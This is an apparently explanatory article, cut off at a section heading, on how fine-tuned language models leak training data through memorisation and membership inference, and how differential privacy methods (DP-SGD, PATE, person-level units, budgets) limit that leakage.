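# PATE and DP-SGD: privacy guarantees for language models fine-tuned on sensitive data

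## What a fine-tuned language model can reveal, and what differential privacy promises

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it in stages. Pretraining uses a vast body of general text to set the network's weights, the numbers, often billions, that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller collection suited to a particular job, such as a hospital's notes for a model that suggests diagnoses, or a company's support chats for one that answers customers. The smaller collection is often the sensitive one. Fine-tuning tends to go over it several times, so a single text can leave a far stronger trace in the weights than a single web page does in pretraining.

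Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on the trace that one record can leave in the output of a computation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and it carries over to model training because a trained model is also computed from data. DP-SGD and PATE are two training methods that satisfy DP. How useful they are depends on how much an ordinary fine-tuned model reveals about its training data.

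### Repeated text

A fine-tuned model leaks data most plainly when it writes out passages of its training data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has made public, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, with names included. Fine-tuning raised the share of test patients for whom the model's top suggested diagnosis was right from 48.6% to 54.8%. But across 10,000 outputs, the model also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, the American legal term for health details tied to an identifiable person. These included 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

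Some matching text is boilerplate that any model could guess, so the fine-tuned model has to be compared with the original. Given the first 500 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of the real text in 28% of its responses, compared with 7% for Llama 3 before fine-tuning. Given only the first 50 tokens, the figures were 2.3% and zero. Stopping the training sooner would not have solved the problem, because in a related model that had already been trained on medical text, matches rose steeply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

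In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic attack, in which the attacker doesn't already have the start of a patient's record. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, another public model, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. This process is similar to fine-tuning, with raw notes as the training text. They then prompted the model with the information in an appointment reminder: the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice. In 95.9% of cases, the output included at least one run of 30 tokens copied from that patient's notes.

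That figure overstates the harm. About 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. The results for sensitive diagnoses are harder to dismiss. Among outputs that mentioned abortion, the model distinguished patients who had had one from those who had not with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The equivalent score for HIV was 0.82. When Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on matched patients whose notes were not in the model's training data, the average score across six diagnoses was 0.22 lower. There was no such gap when the attacker knew only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status.

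### Membership inference

A model can also leak private information without repeating its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given text was in that data. If the data came from an HIV clinic, confirming that a patient's record was included can reveal the patient's diagnosis.

The attack by Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, needs only the fine-tuned model, the original pretrained one, and the probabilities each assigns to the candidate text. It runs as follows:

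1. Pass the text through both models.
2. Keep only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong.
3. At those positions, add up how far fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the correct token (P) and, separately, how far it lowered it (N).
4. Call the text a training text if P/N exceeds a threshold.

The wrong guesses are informative because both models tend to do well on easy tokens, whether or not the text was in the training data. If the fine-tuned model still guesses wrong but has moved towards the right answer, a likely explanation is that it was trained on that text. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift for personal details, where fine-tuning made models markedly more confident about the tokens in those details.

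When GPT-2, a small older model, was fine-tuned on news articles from the XSum dataset, the attack identified 82.6% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of other texts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it still identified 33.1%. Low false-positive rates matter most because an attacker who is often wrong learns little about anyone. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them, reduced the detection rate at 1% false positives to 1.5%, barely above chance. On the larger Llama-2, LoRA reduced it from 99.0% to 17.6%. LoRA's benefit therefore varies with the model, and a better attack could shrink it.

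### Why removing names does not settle it

Stripping identifying details from the data before training helps, but it can leave sensitive information behind. Li and colleagues did not strip these details, and their results would have looked better if they had. But when they read 200 of the model's outputs by hand, they found 30 identifying items that the detection software had missed. Another 98 sensitive items fell outside the standard definition of identifying information: histories of substance use, family relationships, and details of treatment.

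A note can also help identify a person after every listed identifier is removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard tool to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, neighbourhood, type of insurance and local income level, and the year and month of the note. An attacker could search a patient database for everyone who matches the predictions and pick one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common value for each fact.

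A rate of 0.34% is low, and the attack assumes a complete list of patients to search. But Jiang and colleagues gave the attacker no information from social media or other outside sources. Their more important result may be how little identifying information the scrubbing removed. On the same scale, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 78 when predicting a patient's neighbourhood from scrubbed notes and 83 from untouched ones. It scored 59 from the diagnosis alone. The medical content that makes a note useful for training also helps identify the patient, so no list of things to delete can fully anonymise it.

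### The definition

Differential privacy does without such a list. It limits the influence of each record on the result, whatever the record contains.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are the same except that one contains a record the other lacks. These are neighbouring datasets. (What should count as one record is a decision in itself: a note, or everything about a patient.) Let M be a training procedure that uses randomness, with data as its input and a set of weights as its output. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition: M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

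Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition holds in both directions, since either dataset can be D. S can be any outcome someone might worry about, such as the trained model stating Anna's diagnosis when prompted with her name. Suppose that without Anna's record this would happen by chance in one of 1,000 training runs. With her record and ε = 1, its probability is at most about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the formula places no limit on the probability of this event.

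The parameter ε limits how much one record can multiply the probability of an outcome, and δ is a small extra allowance. Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records. A δ of 1/n would allow a procedure that publishes one complete record chosen at random, because each person would be exposed with probability only 1/n.

Differential privacy is defined as a property of the training procedure, so inspecting a finished model cannot reveal its ε. The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If a model learns that a certain drug combination nearly always means HIV, it will suggest HIV for anyone who takes those drugs, including patients who were never in the data, and differential privacy does not prevent that. In the matched test by Ronaghi and colleagues, what the model could infer from public facts was the same for patients inside and outside the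 training data, and DP would not change that. DP would limit the 0.22 gap between the two groups that appeared with appointment details.

### How noise produces the guarantee

To hide one record's effect on a number, it helps to know how large that effect can be. The sensitivity of a computation f is the largest difference between f(D) and f(D′) over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. Counting the notes that mention HIV has sensitivity 1, because one note changes the count by at most 1. When the result is a list of numbers, such as a gradient, the difference is the length of the vector f(D) − f(D′).

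The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ times the sensitivity. For ε below 1, a standard result is that

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough for (ε, δ)-DP. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 this comes to about 9.7. A hospital with 400 such notes would thus publish a number that usually lands within 19 of the truth. The error stays the same size if the hospital has 40,000 such notes, which is why differential privacy gets cheaper as data grows.

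Training a model involves thousands of computations on the data, and their privacy losses accumulate. By the basic composition rule, if one computation is (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and another on the same data is (ε₂, δ₂)-DP, releasing both is (ε₁+ε₂, δ₁+δ₂)-DP. This sum overstates the loss from many noisy steps, so practitioners use an accountant, a calculation that gives a tighter bound. Composition also applies across projects, so a second model that another team fine-tunes on the same notes adds to the same patients' privacy loss.

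Group privacy concerns people who appear in the data more than once. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-DP for one record, the general bound for k records together is kε, with δ growing to k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ. Patients in the corpus of Ronaghi and colleagues had about 14 notes each. For a patient with 14 notes, a per-note guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 becomes ε = 14 and a δ above 6. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound guarantees the patient no protection. A privacy accountant can often give a tighter bound for a specific mechanism, but a per-note figure is still a poor guide to a patient's protection.

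Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, which makes it practical to release a model. Anything computed from the output of a DP procedure, without going back to the private data, keeps the same (ε, δ) guarantee. Users can prompt the model any number of times, compress it, or fine-tune it further on public text without weakening the guarantee for the original training data. The guarantee does not cover private text that a deployer later puts into a prompt, because that text was not part of the training data.

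### What the attacker may know

Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the model's weights, knows how the training worked, and may control every record in the dataset except the one being protected. Much of this access is common with language models. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned open model has its weights, and can usually download the original model too. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), extraction attacks on fine-tuned models often assume access to both. A guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones, such as a customer who can only use a chat window.

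The attacker does not get the random noise. If a team published the seed of its random-number generator, an attacker could recompute the noise and subtract it.

### From ε to attack success

Membership inference gives ε a concrete meaning. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that Anna's record was or was not in the training data, and then studies the released model. With δ near zero, that model is at most e^ε times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies the attacker's odds by that ratio, so the odds can go from 1:1 to at most e^ε:1, and the attacker's certainty that Anna was in the data is at most

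e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Including δ barely changes the ceiling on attack accuracy, which *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives as (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The definition also limits the attacker's true-positive rate at any given false-positive rate. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". Then the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Swapping the two datasets gives another limit, which is tighter when ε is large. The table shows the limits with δ near zero.

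| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Most true positives at 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

The attack on GPT-2 by Ilić and colleagues identified 33.1% of training texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A procedure with ε = 3 rules out that result, barring a statistical fluke, because it limits any attack to 2% at the same false positive rate. Only an ε of at least 5.8 permits such a result. At ε = 8 the ceiling in the table excludes almost no attack, but this alone does not show that training with ε = 8 is pointless.

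That would be a mistake, because these ceilings are worst-case limits, not predictions. They assume the best possible attack by someone who knows every record but one. They also rest on a single pair (ε, δ), which only crudely summarizes the effect of the noise. A mechanism with Gaussian noise satisfies infinitely many such pairs, which together form a curve showing the lowest false-negative rate any attacker can reach at each false-positive rate. Kulynych and colleagues use the whole curve and get much lower ceilings for the same noise.

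Their main example is the state-level release of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6. Under the standard conversion from ε, an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. The full curve limits the rise to 52 points, and to less than 0.001 for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an account of the same work from a European health-data project, describes a case with Gaussian noise in which the risk falls from 99% under the standard conversion to 26%.

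The tighter calculation matters for fine-tuning because it allows less noise, which makes the model better. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and capped the rise in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record at 15 percentage points. Under that cap, accuracy was 52% with the noise required by an older method of calculation and 70% with the smaller amount required by theirs.

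The 52-point figure for the census is still proven to hold against every attacker, while the 0.001 figure depends on a judgement about what the attacker is after and how well they could have guessed it anyway. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose that baseline to make its risk look small. For weights that anyone can download, they suggest using the worst-case figure.

### DP-SGD and PATE in outline

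DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) modifies each step of ordinary training. It computes a separate gradient for each example, which is the direction and size of the weight change based on that example. It then shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. One example can therefore change the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to mask a change of that size.

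PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) divides the private data into separate shares and trains a "teacher" model on each. It then trains a final "student" model only on public inputs that the teachers have labelled by noisy vote. Each record is in only one share, so it can change only one teacher's vote. Because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, the student can reveal no more about that record than the noisy votes do.

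## Deciding whose data is protected and how large the budget may be

Before training, a project team must choose the unit of privacy, which is the data whose presence or absence the noise must hide, and the budget (ε, δ). The unit comes first because the same ε can be a strict guarantee for one unit and a nearly meaningless one for another.

### Notes, sequences and people

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients with ten notes each, and the team trains with ε = 1 using one note as the privacy unit. By group privacy, a patient may then be protected only at ε = 10, which lets an attacker go from a 50% guess to 99.995% certainty. δ grows even faster. For k records, *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), a somewhat tighter factor than the k·e^((k−1)ε) in the previous section.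 With ten notes at ε = 1, this makes δ about 12,800 times larger.

Real collections are less even than this. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned on emails from the Enron Corporation. The median sender wrote 2 of the training emails, the average was 13.2, and the busiest sender wrote 5,049. A per-email guarantee therefore protects the median sender reasonably well but gives the busiest sender almost no protection.

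The unit can also be a fixed-length sequence of tokens. Training code usually cuts text into such sequences, so this is the default unit. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, uses sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its packing step can put several short documents into one sequence or split a long document across several. A long discharge letter would then count as several units, although it concerns one patient.

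Attacks that target a person rather than a single record are practical. Northeastern University's *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* describes an attacker who has a few samples of someone's writing, possibly none of them from the training data, and tries to determine whether the model was fine-tuned on that person's text. On some datasets the attack almost always succeeded. For medical notes, emails and support chats, the privacy guarantee should therefore normally cover everything a person contributed. Protecting individual records is enough if each person contributed only one.

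### Secrets in several people's records

A person-level guarantee usually covers only what someone contributed, but other people may have written about them too. If the unit is the email sender and five colleagues mention Anna's diagnosis, removing Anna's own emails leaves those five mentions in the data. The diagnosis then has only group protection across five senders (k = 5), so a person-level ε of 2 becomes 10. The same problem arises in medical notes when the records of a mother and her two sons all name an inherited disease.

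Duplication similarly weakens the guarantee. The sampling behind VaultGemma could include one document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each repeated sequence separately. With ε = 2 per sequence, the general rule gives ε = 14 for seven copies.

A team can remove duplicates before training, or protect a larger unit such as a family or an email thread. A dataset contains fewer of these larger units, so the noise degrades the model more. No unit will protect every shared secret, because text isn't labeled with the people it concerns.

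### Removing a unit or replacing it

Two definitions of neighbouring datasets are common, and they give different values of ε for the same training run. The previous section used add-or-remove, where one dataset contains one unit that the other lacks. Under replace-one, the datasets are the same size and differ in one unit.

Replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another, so an add-or-remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a replace-one guarantee of 2ε, with δ multiplied by e^ε + 1. In DP-SGD, removing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, but swapping it for an example whose gradient points the opposite way can change the sum by 2C. ε = 4 is therefore a stronger guarantee under replace-one than under add-or-remove, and comparing two published figures requires knowing which definition each one uses.

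Chua and colleagues use add-or-remove. *VaultGemma* uses a variant called zeroing-out, in which a unit's contribution becomes zero while the dataset's size stays fixed. The sum again changes by at most C.

### Training with the person as the unit

DP-SGD can protect whole people in two ways. Both limit how much of each person's text the training uses.

- **Example sampling.** Keep at most G examples per person and discard the rest. Then run ordinary DP-SGD on the pooled examples, with enough extra noise to hide G examples at once.
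- **Person sampling.** At each step, draw people at random. Average the gradients of up to G examples from each person drawn, clip that average to length C, add up the clipped averages and add noise. One person can then change the sum by at most C, however much they wrote.

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared the two using the same amount of computation. Earlier work had converted example sampling's guarantee to the person level with the general group rule, under which ε grows exponentially with the cap G. To make example sampling competitive, they first derived its exact person-level guarantee. In their tests, this ε grew almost in proportion to G at a fixed δ.

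They pretrained a 350-million-parameter model without differential privacy on a web corpus from which they had removed near-duplicates of the fine-tuning data. They then fine-tuned it on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and on CC-News. The Stack Overflow dataset had about 136 million examples from 342,477 users. CC-News had 708,241 examples from 8,759 web domains, with each domain treated as a person. They tried values of ε from 1 to 64 on Stack Overflow and from 1 to 32 on CC-News.

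Person sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every Stack Overflow setting, and its advantage was largest with small ε and a large computing budget. On CC-News, it did better in many but not all settings. Fine-tuning on the private data with either method always improved on the pretrained model, even under a person-level guarantee.

The experiments also produced rules for choosing G. For example sampling, the best cap was close to the median number of examples per person, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News. A higher cap means adding more noise for everyone to protect a few heavy contributors, while a lower one discards too much text. For person sampling, it was better to draw more people per step before taking more examples from each, which held up to 512 people per step on Stack Overflow at ε = 4.

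Two shortcuts limit what these results prove. Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if each step drew its batch at random, but they shuffled the data and worked through it in order, which can give weaker privacy. They warn against doing this when reporting guarantees on sensitive data. For CC-News, they also assumed ten times as many users as the dataset has, so the ε values reported for it describe a larger hypothetical dataset. They report that person sampling does better on CC-News, especially when ε is small, but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, list strict privacy among the exceptions to that result.

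The choice between person sampling and example sampling may matter less than the loss in model quality from person-level protection itself. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with LoRA and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Person sampling reached 33.4 at ε = 1 and 28.3 at ε = 8, compared with 33.5 and 28.5 for example sampling. Without noise, person sampling reached 18.6. Example sampling needs few changes to an existing DP-SGD pipeline, so a team might reasonably accept its slightly higher perplexity.

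Adding people to a dataset reduces the accuracy lost to privacy more than adding text per person does. *Learning with User-Level Privacy* proves for several general learning problems that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of people n grows, but only to 1/√m as the number of samples per person m grows. At those rates, a hospital could halve the loss by doubling the number of patients or by collecting four times as many notes per patient.

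### Google's keyboard models

Person-level private training of language models began with phone keyboards. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues wanted to train next-word prediction on what people type, but for *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) they used public Reddit posts so that others could repeat the experiments. They trained a model with 1.35 million parameters on posts from 763,430 authors, using 1,600 tokens from each. With each author as the unit of protection, they calculated a guarantee of ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

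With privacy, the model's top guess for the next word was right 17.49% of the time, compared with 17.62% without it. McMahan and colleagues estimated the private figure from a smaller run, which used the same noise but about 100 authors per round instead of the 5,000 required for the stated guarantee. In a separate comparison, training on public social media posts instead of real keyboard text lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. These figures suggest that private training on keyboard text should give better accuracy than non-private training on public posts.

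Google later trained keyboard models on real phones, which computed the updates and sent them to a server. Phone owners had no way to check what the server did. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced this one. Phones now encrypt the training text and upload it, and only secure server hardware can decrypt it. That hardware isolates the data from the server's operators and can prove which program it is running. A public log lists the programs that may process each upload, so outsiders can inspect the code that adds the noise. The scheme relies on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the current generation has known security limitations.

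Collecting the data first also reduces the noise needed for a given privacy budget. In the old system, a phone took part whenever it was charging and on Wi-Fi. During 5,000 rounds of training an English model, one phone could contribute eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions. The new system spreads the uploads evenly, so each phone contributes at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. This lowered the noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16 for the same budget.

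Google states these budgets in zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy), which uses a single number ρ suited to Gaussian noise. A standard formula converts it into an ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The production English model had ρ = 0.641. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, a model from the new system had ρ = 0.215 and left typing speed unchanged. At δ = 10⁻⁹, these are ε values of about 7.9 and 4.4. The privacy unit is a device, so someone with two phones counts twice. The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a typical chat model.

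### Setting δ

Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below 1/n but don't specify what n counts. If the unit is the person, n should be at least the number of people. A common choice is δ = n^(−1.1), which is below 1/n. For the hospital with 5,000 patients, this gives δ = 8.5 × 10⁻⁵.

If the unit is a note, n is 50,000 and δ is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. For a patient with ten notes, the factor of 12,800 raises this seemingly stricter δ to 0.087, an allowance of almost 9% for outcomes that ε does not limit. Charles and colleagues take a safer approach, using a person-level guarantee but setting n to the number of examples, which gives a δ of 1.13 × 10⁻⁹ for Stack Overflow.

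In the Gaussian formula from the previous section, the noise depends on δ only through √(ln(1.25/δ)). Lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ therefore requires only about a third more noise, so there is little reason to accept a δ close to 1/n.

### Choosing ε

No such convention exists for ε. One way to choose it is to work backwards from how much an attacker may learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna was in the data, and the hospital wants to keep that estimate from rising above 20%. The odds may then rise from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of 24.75, so ε may be at most ln 24.75, or about 3.2.

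Accuracy also puts pressure on the budget. A team that finds the model useless at ε = 3.2 can raise ε, gather data from more people or drop the project. Data from more people can lower ε a great deal. McMahan and colleagues calculated that with 100 million people in the dataset, the same noise and the same number of people per round would give ε = 1.2 instead of 4.6. Raising ε until the model works is common, and honest enough if the team reports the final value. But that value is then set by the accuracy the team needed, and someone still has to decide whether the risk to patients is acceptable.

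Published values vary widely, and so do the units behind them.

| Work | Unit | ε |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chua and colleagues, research | Email sender or book | 0.5 to 8 |
| Charles and colleagues, research | Site user or web domain | 1 to 64 |
| McMahan and colleagues, research | Reddit author | 4.6 |
| *VaultGemma*, public release | 1,024-token sequence | 2 |
| Daly and colleagues, earlier production keyboard | Device | about 7.9 |
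| Daly and colleagues, new keyboard in live test | Device | about 4.4 |

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance for organisations that have to judge such figures. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes "privacy hazards", the common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the database. A buyer can't test that promise as it stands, but can ask for the unit, the definition of neighbours, ε and δ, and whether the software samples data in the way the privacy calculation assumes. Charles and colleagues' use of shuffled batches shows why the last question matters.

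### The dispute over ε near 8

Researchers disagree about whether an ε near 8 offers meaningful protection. Sceptics point to the worst-case ceilings in the previous section, which rule out almost no attack at ε = 8. A model trained with that ε may still be safe, but the ε does not guarantee it.

The defence is that the full curve for the noise, which Kulynych and colleagues use, gives much lower limits on an attacker's success. Google's earlier keyboard model is a good test, because its training adds Gaussian noise and ρ determines the whole curve. The best attack has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres lie √(2ρ) standard deviations apart, here 1.13. If there is a 50% chance that a device was in the training data, an attacker can guess correctly at most 71% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker finds at most 2.5% of the devices in the training data. Calculated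 from ε = 7.9 alone, both limits would be about 99.96%.

The defenders are right about that model, but the calculation needs ρ or the full details of the noise and sampling. If only "ε = 8" is published, readers can calculate only the worst-case upper bounds. The unit of protection matters as much. For a patient with ten notes, a person-level ε of 8 is a stronger guarantee than a note-level ε of 1.

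### What the budget leaves out

The budget doesn't cover facts that a model could learn without a person's record, or choices that the team makes by looking at the data. The median number of notes per patient, for instance, is a statistic about the patients. Charles and colleagues point out that a private algorithm can estimate it, but they tuned the clipping norm on the data without counting the privacy loss, as many researchers do.

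The largest omission is the pretraining data. A fine-tuning project usually starts from a model that another organisation trained on web text without differential privacy, and the fine-tuning budget doesn't cover that text. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) state the narrower aim of protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction.

### Is web text public?

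Many papers on private fine-tuning call the pretraining data "public", a label that Florian Tramèr and colleagues objected to in 2024. A web page may be open to anyone and still contain a leaked document, an address that somebody else posted, or a message its author meant for a small forum. The people in such text may not have agreed to have a model reproduce it.

*VaultGemma* notes that a model may have memorised personal details before private fine-tuning begins, and that the fine-tuning does not erase them. If the weights are downloadable, attackers can search for those details for as long as they like. Calling the finished model "private" can therefore create a false sense of security. A hospital can avoid this by stating that its guarantee covers only the patients' notes, but that does not protect people whose details are in the web text.

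Google responded by applying DP-SGD to pretraining as well. It trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. Training took 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, and the guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of GPT-2, from 2019, and a Google model of the same size trained without DP-SGD.

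| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much privacy reduces performance, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. The loss is largest in general knowledge, which makes sense because the noise hides facts that appear in only a few sequences, whether or not they are secret. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the share of factual statements in generated text that are correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics,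 VaultGemma and GPT-2 both scored about 39%, while Gemma 3 scored 50%.

The private model did better on memorisation. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case where it continued with the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model tested reproduced some of these continuations. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. Repeated text is an obvious candidate, since the privacy guarantee weakens with every copy.

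VaultGemma therefore addresses only part of the objection. It limits how much any single sequence of 1,024 tokens can affect the model, but a per-sequence ε of 2 gives no useful guarantee to someone who appears on hundreds of web pages. A person-level guarantee would require knowing whom each page is about, and web text isn't labeled with that information. A hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma can at least state a privacy budget for both pretraining and fine-tuning, but it starts from a model that performs roughly like one from 2019.

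## How DP-SGD works and how its budget is counted

DP-SGD adds noise to the sum of clipped gradients at every training step, rather than to the finished weights after ordinary training. It is hard to know how much noise the finished weights would need, because there is no useful general bound on how far one record can move them. Abadi and colleagues point out that noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless.

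### One training step

Before training, the team chooses a learning rate η, a number of steps T, an expected batch size L, the clipping norm C and the noise multiplier σ. With N examples in the dataset, each step runs as follows:

1. Include each example in the batch independently with probability q = L/N.
2. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient g of its own loss at the current weights.
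3. Replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Gradients of length C or less stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients. Then add a separate random draw to each coordinate of the sum, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by L to get a noisy average gradient.
6. Subtract η times that average from the weights.

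DP-SGD takes more memory and time than ordinary training because it needs each example's gradient, or at least the gradient's length, rather than only the average gradient of a batch. The next section covers ways to reduce both.

Step 5 divides by the expected batch size because the actual size is private information. Removing Anna's record can shrink a batch by one, and dividing by the actual size would then change the weight of every other example in the average.

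### A worked example

Suppose a toy model has two weights, and a batch of three examples gives the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.8). Let C = 1 and σ = 1. The gradients have lengths 5, 0.5 and 1, so clipping changes only the first, which becomes (0.6, 0.8). The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 2.0), and the algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate.

In about 38% of draws, the noise reverses the sign of the first coordinate, so the update moves the first weight the wrong way. The noise reverses the sign of the second coordinate in about 2% of draws.

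In a batch of 2,000 examples with the same mix of gradients, the clipped average is still (0.1, 0.67), but the standard deviation of its noise falls to 1/2,000, or 0.0005, per coordinate. This is why private training works best with large batches.

Clipping also changes the update's direction. The unclipped gradients add up to (2.7, 5.2), which points about 19 degrees away from the clipped sum, because clipping reduces the influence of the longest gradient. A larger C would distort the direction less but require more noise, since the noise is proportional to C.

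The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a version of GPT-2 with 125 million weights, noise of 0.0005 per coordinate makes a vector about 5.6 long, while the average of the clipped gradients is at most 1 long. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) found that larger pretrained models did better when fine-tuned at the same privacy budget, although many researchers had expected DP-SGD to fail on large models because of this noise.

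### Why clipping comes before averaging

Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they usually clip the batch's average gradient. This doesn't work for privacy because a single example's gradient can be long enough to dominate the average. Clipping the average limits its length but not that example's influence on its direction.

If the team clips only the average gradient, Anna's example can change it by as much as 2C, however many other examples are in the batch. This happens when the clipped average has length C and adding her example reverses its direction. If the team instead clips each gradient before averaging, her example can change the average by at most C/L. With L = 2,000, that is 1/4,000 of 2C, so the average needs only 1/4,000 as much noise for the same protection.

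### DP-Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. It keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares. DP-Adam, the version used by Li, Tramèr and colleagues, computes both from the noisy average gradient ḡ of step 5:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)ḡ

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)ḡ²

The weights θ then change by

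θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + γ).

Here β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages, γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. None of these calculations uses the private data again, so by post-processing, DP-Adam has the same privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with the same sampling, clipping and noise.

DP-Adam scales gradients differently from ordinary Adam because its second-moment estimate, v, includes the noise. Suppose the noise in a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.0005. If the true gradient there is 0.0001, √v̂ settles near 0.00051. If the true gradient is ten times smaller, √v̂ settles near 0.00050. DP-Adam therefore scales the two gradients almost identically, whereas ordinary Adam would scale them very differently.

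### How sampling reduces the cost of a step

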